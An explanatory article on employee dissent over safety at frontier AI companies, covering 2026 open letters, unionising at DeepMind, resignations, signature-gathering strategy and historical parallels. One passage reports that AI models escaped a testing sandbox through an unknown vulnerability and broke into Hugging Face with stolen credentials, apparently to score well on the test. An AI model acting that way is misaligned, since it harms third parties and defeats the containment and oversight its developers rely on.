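# Staff dissent and collective action over safety at AI companies

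## Who objects, to what, and by what means

Staff dissent at AI companies is the effort by researchers, engineers and other employees to change how safely their employers build AI systems, or what customers may do with them. It dates to at least 2018, when thousands of Google employees petitioned against a Pentagon contract, and it grew sharply in 2026. Most of it takes place at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (chiefly through its research arm, Google DeepMind) and Meta. These are the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models. Much of the argument is about safety practice, the steps a company takes to prevent harm from its models: testing, security, limits on use, decisions to delay or stop, and protection for staff who raise concerns.

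### The staff and their pay

These companies have small workforces for their value. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which draws on the company's stock-market filing. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and hoped to reach about 8,000, according to unnamed Financial Times sources cited by Fortune (2026). Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart updated in July, still listed roughly 4,500. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, put Google DeepMind's London staff at around 1,000, while Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, put it at 1,200.

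A large part of these people's pay comes as company shares or as options to buy shares at a fixed price. On 30 June 2026 the outstanding options at Anthropic were worth $98.2 billion more than it would have cost the holders to exercise them. That averages about $18.5 million each across 5,300 people, but the actual distribution is unknown and probably very uneven, since early employees received theirs at much lower prices. In April shareholders, including current and former staff, sold about $4.66 billion of stock in a sale that the company arranged. Much of the rest is locked up. After Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, eligible holders could transfer up to 10% of their covered securities from the first trading day and a further 35% after the company's annual results.

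Shares can therefore make dissent easier or harder. Someone who sold in April can afford to resign, while a colleague whose options have yet to vest has a reason to stay and to avoid anything that hurts the price. The shares don't give employees much control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of employee stock whose holders vote only on a limited set of matters, while the co-founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

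Few of these employees belong to unions. In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs do, compared with about 10% in other jobs, according to official figures cited by Steinhorn. In Britain, about 12% of all private-sector workers are union members, and software engineers are especially rare among them, according to *顺应新劳工法 谷歌英国允许工会进入办公室招募会员*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

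Explanations differ for why few engineers at technology firms join unions. A New York Times opinion article republished by IPS Journal gives the usual one, that well-paid engineers see themselves as professionals on management's side, and adds that American law lets employers delay recognition of a union for months or years. Gizmodo puts more weight on how aggressively technology firms find and break up organising efforts. American law cannot be the full explanation, because British engineers rarely join unions either, under quite different law. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of pay from that of employer resistance. The situation in Britain may also be changing, as employers there have had to let unions in to recruit since 30 October 2026. ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* describes one of the first such deals.

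Sources disagree about how much power staff have without a union. The IPS Journal article argues that engineers who build generative AI are expensive to hire and hard to replace. An essay in the online publication Obsolete agrees but thinks the advantage is temporary, because AI researchers are automating their own jobs. Current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had already weakened them, although Steinhorn says DeepMind itself has not laid anyone off in years. Optimists often cite OpenAI's reinstatement of its dismissed chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI’s Picket Line?* (2026) treats it as a sign of what employees can do. But that dispute was over who should run the company, so it is weak evidence that staff can change safety practice against the wishes of the person in charge.

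### Three grievances

Three complaints travel under the name of safety, and they call for different remedies.

One objection is to military and surveillance use. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse any Pentagon contract for classified work. They feared that Google's AI would be used for mass surveillance or in lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision, and they argued that only a complete refusal of classified work could rule this out. A model that works as its makers intended can still do this kind of harm, so better testing would not satisfy the signers, who want limits on customers.

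A separate fear is loss of control, in which companies build systems faster than anyone can learn to govern them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026 and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", according to a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times. Most people with this fear propose pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast AI capabilities advance. Pacing may include slowing down but does not have to mean stopping.

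The third complaint concerns staff's freedom to speak about the other two. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, made public an employment contract that forbids researchers to voice negative opinions of DeepMind for life. This is a non-disparagement clause, which bars criticism of an employer, often after the person has left. Such a clause can deter whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone able to act on it. The prospect of retaliation, or punishment for raising a concern or acting with colleagues, can also deter them. Liguori says she found no other frontier AI company with so restrictive a clause, but this is her own research, not an independent survey. DeepMind is looking to amend the contracts, according to Steinhorn.

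One person may hold all three complaints, which is partly why outsiders treat them as one. But people with different complaints sometimes object to what the others emphasise. Liguori left over military contracts and thinks that talk of "rogue" models lets executives avoid responsibility for choices they are making now, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. A current DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Americans in the industry worry more about human extinction than about defence contracts. A company can also give way on one complaint but not another. Anthropic, for example, had refused the Pentagon's terms months before Coxon resigned from the company.

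### The two events behind most of the action in 2026

The grievance over military use of AI became most acute in a contract negotiation between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. In early March 2026 the Pentagon formally declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave military contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's AI. OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the military's main AI supplier. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes these events and shows that Anthropic's position was narrower than many of its admirers assumed. Its model Claude was already helping to analyse data for American strikes in Iran, and its chief executive, Dario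 Amodei, objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run them.

In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". By early May, Nolan reported, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar contracts. These agreements turned a dispute between one company and the government into one inside the other companies.

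It is unclear whether the legal dispute is over. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, reports that a federal court in California ruled the designation unlawful retaliation on 27 August and closed the case. But The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) described the legal battle as ongoing on 18 November. An appeal or a second lawsuit would explain the discrepancy.

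An incident at OpenAI in July triggered fears of losing control of AI. The company was testing the hacking ability of two models, its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased research system, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and further exploits, apparently looking for material that would help them score well on the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. An independent investigation in August found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had joined the attack, The Information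 reported.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, nine people told The New York Times, and many agreed that the industry was building AI too quickly. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published a statement asking the American government to help build tools for pacing AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. The statement had more signatures than any other action in 2026, but it was unusual as dissent because it asked nothing of the signers' own employers.

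By late November the argument inside the companies had moved on to what they should do with models already built. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described two factions. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem of controlling the strongest models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. Scholars call a markedly more extreme wing of a movement a radical flank, and it may strengthen or weaken the moderates' position. The 80 or more researchers, executives and academics who called Anthropic reckless on the eve of its flotation could become a radical flank for its staff, though they acted from outside the company.

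Management has also acted. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, for its next system until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Hours later Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI's capability may exceed people's (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). What employees had told Mills six days earlier cannot explain all of Anthropic's delay, because a company spokesperson had already mentioned pretraining delays in Mills's article.

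### The means, from cheap to costly

The easiest way for employees to object is internally, through a message in an office channel, a question at a staff meeting or a direct appeal to an executive. Some employees urged a pause this way after Coxon's resignation. The next easiest is to sign an open letter, a public statement that people sign to show shared support, which is called a petition when it asks someone to act. Signing takes a minute, and having other signatories offers some protection. By September, some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the letters they had signed.

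An employee who issues a public warning does so alone, under their own name. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, said that people had long avoided such statements for fear of seeming alarmist. Employees who resign give up more, because they lose their salary, usually any unvested shares, and all influence from within. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, had that loss of influence in mind when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and urged those who remained to think about how to use the leverage they keep by staying.

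Unionizing takes many people years of effort. The union first seeks recognition, which means the employer accepts, voluntarily or by legal order, that the union bargains for a defined group of employees, called the bargaining unit. Collective bargaining follows, in which the employer and the union negotiate to reach a joint agreement. DeepMind's London staff are attempting this now. As a last resort, employees can stop work. In a research strike, they refuse to do research that would improve the company's models but continue their other work. The Communication Workers Union has named research strikes as part of its campaign at DeepMind. In April, Liguori staged what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to stop working. She believes a strike could do great damage to AI companies, but she told Steinhorn she was not saying one was close.

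The ranking is rough. Joining a union can have much milder consequences for an employee than resigning, and a sit-in may end in dismissal, as it did for some American Google employees in 2024. The law also affects the consequences. In the United States, it protects employees from punishment for much concerted activity, meaning action over their work that they take together or that one takes for others.

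### Main actions, 2018 to December 2026

The table lists some of the main actions. The last entry is an anonymous disclosure to the press, which some would not count as collective action.

| Date | Company | People | Demand or message | Addressee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | Thousands signed; several resigned | Leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage | Google's management | Nolan |
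| 2024 | Google | American staff in sit-ins; Google fired some | Opposition to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government | Google's management | HR NEWS |
| Feb 2026 | Google DeepMind | Liguori and fellow demonstrators | No AI in the military "kill chain" | DeepMind's management | HR NEWS |
| Apr 2026 | Google | More than 600 | Refuse all classified military work | Sundar Pichai | IPS Journal |
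| May 2026 | Google DeepMind | Union members, for about 1,000 staff | Union recognition; an end to military use | DeepMind's management | Nolan |
| 28 Jul 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | More than 1,200 | Help to build the tools for pacing | US government | Nolan |
| 8 Sep 2026 | Anthropic | One (Coxon) | Companies are gambling with lives | The public | The Irish Times |
| Sep 2026 | Several | Some staff; no public count | Pause until proper safeguards exist | Their own executives | The Irish Times |
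| Oct 2026 | Google DeepMind | One (Liguori) | Human oversight of military AI; freedom to criticise | Colleagues and the public | Steinhorn |
| 12 Nov 2026 | Google DeepMind | Two unions, for about 1,000 staff | A ballot on union recognition | Central Arbitration Committee, a British state body | Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) |
| 24 Nov 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | More than two dozen sources, not all of them staff | The strongest models may be unsafe to release; some say stop training | The press | Mills |

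## Writing a petition and gathering signatures

Before anyone signs an open letter, its organisers have to decide what to demand and from whom, who may sign and under what name, how to check where signers work, and when to publish. Two letters from 2026 show why these decisions matter. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. In July, employees of nearly a dozen companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the statement to the American government that came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

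### Two letters that crossed company lines

When the February letter appeared, the Pentagon was asking Google and OpenAI to agree to the terms that Anthropic had refused. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the signers wanted the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to allow two uses of their models that Anthropic had also refused: domestic mass surveillance and killing people without human oversight.

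The organisers wrote one letter for staff at two rivals, Google and OpenAI, to counter what the signers saw as the Pentagon's strategy of exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in. That strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). If Google's executives expect OpenAI to accept, they have little to gain by refusing, because the Pentagon will get a model anyway and Google will lose the contract. Evidence that OpenAI's staff would resist makes refusing look less futile. But staff can speak only for themselves, while executives sign the contracts, and OpenAI still replaced Anthropic as the military's main supplier.

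The letter's stated aim was to create "shared understanding and solidarity", which is a good reason to keep a letter narrow. Employees of two competitors could agree on two refusals that a third competitor had already made. Each further demand would have lost some signatures and made it less clear what the remaining signers agreed on.

The open letter kept gaining signatures after it became public. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines* gave an early count of nearly 50 signers at OpenAI and 175 at Google. The total was close to a thousand by the time TechRadar published *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

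The July letter is three short paragraphs long. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan noted that they did not ask any company to slow down now.

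Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the project, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the public list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The letter's site, also titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), showed 1,171 on 29 July. The programmer Simon Willison saw 1,324 in early August, and the site showed 1,386 in mid-September. The total was still 1,386 in November, when Pielemeier's *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026) compared the letter with three others. About 82% of that total had signed by the end of the first day.

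Almost half of those first-day signers worked at Anthropic. Andrew Trask also estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by that evening, using employee counts from LinkedIn. His figures appear in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post by the AI commentator thezvi.

| Company | Signers counted by akrolsmir | Share of the list | Signers counted by Trask | Share of staff, by Trask's estimate |
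|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 199 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | not given | not given |
| Others | 18 | 2% | not given | not given |

Trask's figure for OpenAI is probably too low. He found 10,473 people on LinkedIn who listed OpenAI as their employer, more than twice the 4,500 or so on Palazzolo's organisation chart that month. If the smaller number is right, nearly 8% of OpenAI's staff had signed. Either way, about nine in ten employees at the most heavily represented company had not signed, though we can't infer from this how many had seen the letter or disagreed with it.

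### One demand or several, and to whom

Earlier open letters about AI suggest that company leaders are more willing to sign when a letter makes few demands. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares three of them. Prominent academics signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but few leaders of AI companies did, the best known being Elon Musk. Later that year, all the major company leaders signed the Statement on AI Risk, which mentioned extinction but proposed no restrictions. The Superintelligence Statement of 2025 called for restrictions, and no company leader had signed it as of October 2025. Three letters are too few to isolate the effect of wording, since the organisers and the political circumstances also differed.

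Some staff still choose to cover many issues in one petition. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice combined surveillance in Gaza, drone warfare, deportations and the wider harms of AI in a single letter to their colleagues and employer. A letter like this can bring together people with different grievances and start a discussion among them. But management can concede the easiest item and claim to have listened, and anyone who objects to one item has a reason not to sign.

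A narrow demand can also be hard to enforce. In April, Google staff went beyond February's demand for two refusals and asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* explains that they did so because the forbidden uses could occur on a classified network without employees' knowledge. Staff could not have checked whether Google kept a promise to prevent only those two uses. The broader demand would have been easier to verify, but it required Google to give up far more business.

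A petition should be addressed to someone who can grant its request. Pichai could turn down a contract on his own authority, but neither he nor any other recipient of an internal letter could make OpenAI or a Chinese company slow down. That is the case for addressing the July letter to a government. But signers who write to a government ask nothing of their employers, who could act sooner.

Staff can use more than one route. In February more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. They asked for the same two limits on Gemini, according to The Decoder. A sympathetic executive can press the case in meetings that staff don't attend, but may not have the power to decide it.

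### Who signs, and under what name

The July organisers accepted signatures from any employee of a frontier AI company. Their signatories include chief scientists, a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, from small companies such as Thinking Machines and Inherent as well as large ones. Accepting all staff gives a larger total, but that total can't be presented as a count of AI experts.

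It also drew signatures from people with quite different complaints. Jacob Coxon, who later left Anthropic over the loss of control, signed it, as did Sofia Liguori, who later left DeepMind over military contracts. In the published comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The 1,386 signatures therefore show support for having the option to slow down, but not necessarily for using it.

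Organisers must also decide whether to let executives sign. Amodei, several of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed in July. Their names attracted attention and gave junior staff some protection, since a manager would find it hard to punish someone for signing what the chief executive had signed. But the organisers needed a text that executives could accept. An executive's signature also doesn't commit the company. On the day that Meta's chief scientist signed, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

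A middle course is to recruit senior people who rank below the letter's recipient. More than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers signed the April letter to Pichai. Their signatures gave it weight without giving him a say over the wording.

Almost a quarter of the first-day signers in July withheld their names, and the site listed each of them as "Anonymous" beside their employer's name. One OpenAI employee appears under his online pseudonym, roon. He said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler". The change was harmless, but it shows that signers depend on organisers to decide what the public sees.

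Anonymity makes it harder to know whether signers are real employees, and most ways of checking leave a record. A confirmation message to a work email address is good evidence of employment, but the employer runs the mail server and could see it. A form that requires a company login has the same problem. A photograph of a staff badge can be checked without the employer knowing, but it gives the organisers a picture that identifies the signer. A colleague can vouch for someone without creating any document, but this is slow and works badly across companies. Organisers can reduce the risk of signers being identified by deleting the evidence as soon as they have checked it and keeping only the employer's name and a tally, though signers have to trust them to do so.

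A stored list of signers is dangerous because its owner may change or lose control of it. IPTF's *Resilient civic participation*, a post on a website of the Ethereum cryptocurrency project, cites Venezuela, where 2.4 million people signed a petition to hold a recall vote on President Hugo Chávez in 2004. Luis Tascón, a member of the National Assembly, published the list of signers. The post recommends a system that never creates a list and keeps only a count. For AI staff, that would remove much of what made the July letter persuasive, because a count wouldn't show that chief scientists had signed. It would be more practical to publish the names of signers who choose to be named and keep only a count of the others.

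Nobody can reliably take back a published name. Hundreds of current and recently dismissed employees of the American Environmental Protection Agency signed a "Declaration of Dissent" in 2025. The public version later appeared without their names, Singh reported, while the agency announced that it had zero tolerance for officials who unlawfully undermined government policy. Anyone who had saved the earlier version still had the names. The July letter has the same problem, since a stranger, akrolsmir, had put all 867 names on another website within hours.

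Where signatures are gathered also matters. SpaceX employees who wrote a letter about their company's leadership in 2022 shared it in internal Microsoft Teams channels, the largest of which had about 2,600 members, mostly engineers. Colleagues could sign through a survey or a QR code, and the letter's site had about 3,000 visitors, according to Space Today. The employer's own channels gave the writers a large audience quickly, but management could watch them. The writers had also planned to leave printed copies around production and food areas, where many staff don't sit at a computer all day, but nobody dared to do it before the firings began.

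### Why people wait for others

Many people who agree with a letter still want to see who else has signed before signing it themselves. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a crowd that might riot, but the same arithmetic applies to a petition.

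Suppose a company has 100 employees with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 signs without waiting for anybody. The person with threshold 1 sees one signature and adds a second, which is enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have signed.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so the petition ends with one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. An outsider would see a united workforce in one company and a lone eccentric in the other, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both. Granovetter concluded that we can't infer what individuals want from what a crowd does.

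More generally, let N(k) be the number of people whose threshold is k or lower. Once k people have signed, signing continues if N(k) is greater than k and stops if it equals k. In the first company, N(k) is always k + 1, so one more person is always ready to sign. In the second, N(1) is 1, so signing stops after one signature.

Anonymity can restart a stalled petition because it makes signing safer and so lowers some thresholds. If the person whose threshold rose to 2 would sign anonymously after seeing one other signature, the second company's petition goes all the way to 100 again. But this assumes that colleagues count an anonymous signature as much as a named one. If they count only named signatures, the next person, who needs two, sees one name and one "Anonymous" and doesn't sign, so the petition stops at two signatures. Anonymity helps more when people are waiting for safety in numbers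 than when they want to know whether someone they respect has signed.

Organisers can also collect signatures privately and promise to publish the letter only when they reach a set number, the release number. Each signer then knows that their name will stay private until enough colleagues have signed. Suppose the organisers in the second company set the release number at 50. Everyone with a threshold of 49 or lower can safely sign, because at least 49 others will have signed by the time the letter is published. There are exactly 50 such people, so the letter is published, and the remaining staff then sign one by one as their thresholds are met. In general, a release number m works if N(m − 1) is at least m.

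In this example, if one of those 50 people is on holiday, the organisers have 49 signatures and cannot publish. But failure would harm the signers much less than it would in an open petition, because nobody outside the organising group learns who they are. In an open petition, the first signer's name would be the only one in public until someone else signed. With a release number, signers must still trust the organisers to keep the list secret and count honestly.

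The July letter fits this picture in some respects. Bloomberg's Metz and Ghaffary wrote in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees circulated it privately before publication. It appeared with most of its eventual signatures already in place. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Senior people also joined after publication. Ilya Sutskever and Shane Legg are near the top of the September list but absent from the same part of the July one. A simpler explanation is also consistent with all of this, namely that most signers would have signed alone and only needed somebody to send them the link. Granovetter's example also treats all signatures as equal, while a famous name probably persuades more people than an unknown one.

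Waiting for more signatures also carries a risk, because the decision may come first. The February signers had to publish while the Pentagon was still negotiating. Google's staff had about 560 signatures in April when the company was reportedly close to its classified contract, and Google agreed to the contract before the end of the month. The July organisers had no such deadline, but they had only a short period in which the Hugging Face break-in was getting wide attention. They also could not have kept the petition quiet for long, since Bloomberg had already reported that it was circulating.

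### What the July letter left out

Critics quickly pointed out that the July signers had asked nothing of their own employers. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. The day after the petition was published, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It is reasonable to doubt that a staff petition is dissent when the company helped write it and it demands nothing of the company.

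Altman could have meant that executives negotiated the text, or only that OpenAI employees helped draft it. He didn't identify any phrase that OpenAI added or removed. Anthropic's staff, who had no reason to protect OpenAI, supplied the largest group of signatures. Still, both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed the letter, which companies rarely do with petitions that threaten them.

Other critics thought the wording played down the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless development stops, went through the text clause by clause. He welcomed the admission that AI's capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to control them. But he objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a benefit that needs some extra care. He also thought readers could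 take "address emerging risks" to mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity.

thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous and believes the organisers were right to make it so. His argument is that people could sign without accepting any particular account of the danger and without believing that the time to slow down had come. He thinks that no stronger text would have attracted so many signers of such seniority. This is a judgement, and to test it we would need to know who turned down stronger drafts. The comments do offer some support. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether or when it would be necessary to slow AI development, only that there should be a plan for doing so. Another OpenAI signer said that she or he was "not in favor of stopping". Neither would be likely to sign a demand for an immediate slowdown.

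That defence explains why the letter contains no call to slow down. It is a less convincing explanation for why the letter contains no demand of employers, because signers themselves had proposed modest ones. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to begin with more transparency about how companies train their models and use them internally. Asking employers for either would have been compatible with the rest of the letter. The organisers might have lost some executives' signatures, since an executive who signs a demand for transparency can expect staff to ask when it will start.

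The signers had an answer to Sinofsky, which is that a company that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals. That argument is stronger for a long slowdown than for a short one, because a company evidently can stop by itself for a while. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. The economist Christian Catalini made the opposite objection, that China would have no reason to wait if American companies slowed down. The signers had partly anticipated this by asking for an international effort, but they didn't explain how to bring China into one.

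I think the July letter was effective at showing that concern was widespread and reached senior staff, but it put little pressure on the signers' employers. A group that wants to do both could first publish a broad statement, then use the network it has built to make a specific demand of each company, written without executives.

### The Szilard petition of July 1945

Several July signers compared AI to the atomic bomb, and the scientists who built the bomb had their own petition. In 1939, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade the American government to start atomic research. By the summer of 1945, he was working at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and Germany, which he had feared would build a bomb first, had surrendered.

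Szilard's first draft, dated 3 July, asked President Harry Truman not to use atomic bombs at that stage of the war. He softened it to win more support. The final version, dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use them unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibility before deciding. Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed it.

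He had much less success at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists were designing and assembling the bomb. Szilard asked the physicist Edward Teller to circulate the petition there. By Teller's later account, he consulted the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, who opposed it, and Teller did not circulate it. The scientists there therefore had little chance to learn what their colleagues thought, and secrecy rules prevented Szilard from reaching them through the press.

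Secrecy also determined how the petition travelled. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, to send through official channels. Compton forwarded it on 24 July to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it the next day to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves, who wanted to use the bomb, kept the petition until 1 August, then sent it to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Truman was still in Germany that day, at the Potsdam conference, and there is no evidence that he saw the petition. On 25 July, the army had issued the order to use the bomb. An American aircraft dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August.

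Truman might well have gone ahead even if the petition had reached him without delay. On 1 June, a committee advising Stimson had recommended using the bomb, and later that month a panel of senior scientists that included Oppenheimer and Compton had reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The signers had also lost whatever leverage their work had given them. The first test had succeeded on 16 July, the day before the date on the final text, so the army would still have had its bombs if they had all resigned that week.

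The AI companies' staff could publish their letter in July 2026, and officials in Washington could read it the same day without a general deciding whether to pass it on. The companies also still needed the staff's work. Szilard's experience is a closer match for staff who object to classified contracts, because secrecy can also keep them from learning what their employer's models are doing until the decision has been made.

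## Warning the public, resigning, or staying to organise

An employee who has signed a petition and seen nothing change can object more loudly or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice means trying to change an organisation, by anything from talking to a manager to protesting in public. Exit means leaving it, as an employee, a member or a customer.

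### Exit and voice

Departures hurt an organisation without explaining what is wrong. Complaints explain the problem, but managers can easily ignore them if the people complaining have nowhere else to go. Complaints are therefore most effective when the person complaining could plausibly leave. Hirschman also noticed that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained, tend to leave first.

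Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are seriously worried about its safety practice. If 100 of those leave and the company replaces them with people who aren't worried, it works about as fast as before, but the worried share of its researchers falls from 20% to 10%. If it can't find good replacements, it slows down. Much of the argument about leaving depends on which would happen.

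Hirschman treated organisations whose products affect everyone, including people who have left, as a separate case. Someone can avoid a bad car by no longer buying it, but a researcher who leaves Anthropic is still affected by its models, which is a reason to stay and try to prevent the worst. He warned that this reason seems stronger as things get worse, so a person can stay far too long. His example was the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to treat them as the resident doubters, listening to them politely and continuing with the war.

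Resignation gets attention because giving up a job over a concern gives outsiders a reason to believe the person. But an employee can resign only once, and afterwards they can't read internal documents, speak in the meeting that decides on a release, or threaten to leave.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI and wanted to criticise it risked losing equity they had already earned. Many employees received more of their pay in profit participation units, a kind of equity, than in salary, and they could sell the units only when the company held a sale. Under the papers they signed on joining, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release usually means giving up legal claims, so few people thought much about it. But the document OpenAI gave them when they left also contained a lifelong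 non-disparagement clause and forbade them to tell anyone the clause existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, published the terms on 17 May. OpenAI was already losing senior safety staff. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), had just resigned. In a post quoted in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time "until we finally reached a breaking point".

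Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Altman approved the documents by signing them, but he may not have read the provision. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had likewise agreed not to disparage them, and said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers.

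Even if Altman was right that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, the threat of losing it could still keep former employees quiet. The secrecy term made this worse, because outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was contented or afraid to speak.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Spokesman-Review reported that they included current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but 11 of the 13 came from OpenAI. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo. Of those seven, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at a frontier AI company. All four signers who were still at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

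They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. To set up a process, verifiably anonymous, for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To let current and former staff raise concerns about risks in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
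4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

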